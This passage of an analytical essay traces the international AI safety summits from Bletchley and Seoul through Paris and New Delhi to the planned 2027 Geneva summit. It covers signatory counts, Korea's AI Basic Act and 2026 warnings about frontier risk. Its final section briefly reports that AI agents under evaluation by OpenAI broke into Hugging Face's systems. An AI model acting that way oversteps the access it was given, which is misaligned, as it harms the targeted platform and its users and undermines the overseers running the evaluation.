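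The US government also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. The Biden administration had joined both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and sent a vice-president who openly opposed the safety agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had expected the hosts to respect the Bletchley process, admits that he underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He thinks the break came at Paris and that the Seoul summit had advanced Bletchley's aims.

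If the Seoul leaders had named safety as their only goal, Macron would still have wanted investment, and Trump would still have won the election. The French hosts would have had to depart from a text more recent and stricter than the Bletchley Declaration, which might have embarrassed them a little. But they could have quoted Bletchley's passages on innovation and inclusion, and a non-binding text would not have stopped them, just as Bletchley had not stopped Korea from departing from its emphasis within seven months.

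The Seoul Declaration was at most a minor cause of the turn away from safety in Paris and New Delhi. It removed one possible objection to a change that France wanted anyway, and that the new American government wanted even more. The Oxford memo of 2025 also places the turn between Seoul and Paris. This judgement could change if planning papers from Paris or New Delhi showed that officials relied on the three goals when they set their programmes.

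### The goals at home in Korea

South Korea's government kept using the three goals after Yoon, the president who promoted them, left office, so its record is another way to test whether they push safety aside. President Lee Jae Myung, who belongs to a rival party, cited them when he spoke about AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025.

Korea's main AI law is meant to serve more than one of the three goals. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Lee took office, and it came into force in January 2026. Its full title pairs the development of AI with the creation of a foundation of trust. Much of it supports the industry, through measures such as data centres, training and help for small firms. It also sets duties for "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of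 computing power to assess and reduce the models' risks.

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a frontier developer would barely notice, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Six civil society groups objected in 2024 to a bill without penalties, and the law that passed has small ones. Still, the Act places a legal duty on developers of the largest models, which is more than any summit has done. The goal of innovation seems to have softened Korea's safety rules without removing them, so a government can name all three goals and still legislate on frontier AI if it wants to.

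### More signatures, less content

The number of endorsements rose steeply after Seoul. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is the fairest comparison, had the support of 27 countries, while the Paris statement had 58 and the New Delhi statement 89. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, joined the Seoul statement. Seven signed in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, although Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but not in New Delhi.

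Over the same period, the content on frontier risk shrank from several detailed paragraphs to none. In Scharpf's terms, supporters would say the summits gained input legitimacy and sceptics would say they lost output legitimacy, though both claims need some qualification.

Signing a text shows that a government accepted it, but is only weak evidence that the government helped to shape it. India's turn as host was a gain for the Global South, because a host chooses the subjects. Nolan reports that people widely expected the New Delhi declaration on the Friday, and that it came out late on Saturday. The delay is a small sign that governments bargained over the wording. But it is not known how many of the 89 countries took part in any bargaining, and some, such as small island states, may have received only a finished text.

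More governments may also have signed because the declaration committed them to so little. Every initiative in it is voluntary, so endorsing it carries almost no risk, and the United States and the UK, which had refused to sign the Paris text, accepted this weaker one a year later. If governments sign because a text requires nothing of them, the number of signatures is weak evidence that they would accept a rule on frontier models.

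It is clearer that the later summits produced less. If the summits' purpose is still the one the UK set in 2023, the official programmes in Paris and New Delhi contributed very little to it. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, given the lack of tangible results. They preferred to work through existing bodies, including those the UN was setting up. Much of the remaining work on frontier risk continued outside the main events, in the network of institutes and the scientific report.

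Countries that came for access to AI would judge the output differently, but they too had reasons for disappointment. The Current AI initiative had funding, but the New Delhi declaration specified none for most of what governments took note of there. Companies supplied the larger sums, such as the $50 billion that Microsoft said it was on track to invest in bringing AI to lower-income countries by the end of the decade. A country that relies on such investment depends on the investor's plans, and its government had hoped inclusion would reduce that dependence.

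Four summits are too few to show that larger summits produce weaker texts, especially since each had a different host and the American government changed halfway through the series. The first two summits also count against a simple rule, because 28 countries endorsed Bletchley's strong language on frontier risk and 27 accepted more specific language in Seoul, and many of the poorer ones were in both groups. Nobody has yet held a summit of ninety countries whose hosts wanted a section on frontier risk. Until someone does, the thin texts of Paris and New Delhi are better evidence about those two hosts than about large meetings in general.

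### Geneva and the alarms of 2026

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026 in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the summit, and estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but are to have no influence on the agenda.

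The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. All three Seoul goals appear here, with inclusion in "for all" and safety named again after its absence from New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications calls the two priorities "complementary", which is slightly more definite than Seoul's "inter-related" but still gives no guidance for when they conflict.

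The detailed agenda for the Geneva summit was still open in December 2026. The organisers plan preparatory events and consultations, called Road to Geneva, and say the framework should leave room for developments in a fast-moving field. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, including Seoul, and to help less well-resourced communities navigate the many forums on AI. Switzerland also wants to press for the participation of developing countries.

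Meanwhile, the risks of frontier AI became much harder to dismiss as science fiction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies supported him.

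Frontier risk seems to have been on intergovernmental agendas that year, but the dates do not show that these events put it there. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. According to a UN News preview published the day before and republished as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the meeting's central question was whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without causing "catastrophic harm". That phrase is stronger than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations, and the meeting had many more participants than either declaration had signatories. But the meeting took place three weeks before the open letter, so it cannot have been a response to the letter.

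Not all the speeches at the Dialogue matched the preview. According to La Télé, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as the threats to recognise. None of these is a frontier risk in the sense used at Bletchley. The Swiss government settled its plans for the 2027 summit two weeks after the open letter and before the September appeal from the company heads, and its announcement did not mention frontier AI. Anyone who wants the Geneva programme to cover weapons, loss of control or the pace of development can still ask for this during the consultations.
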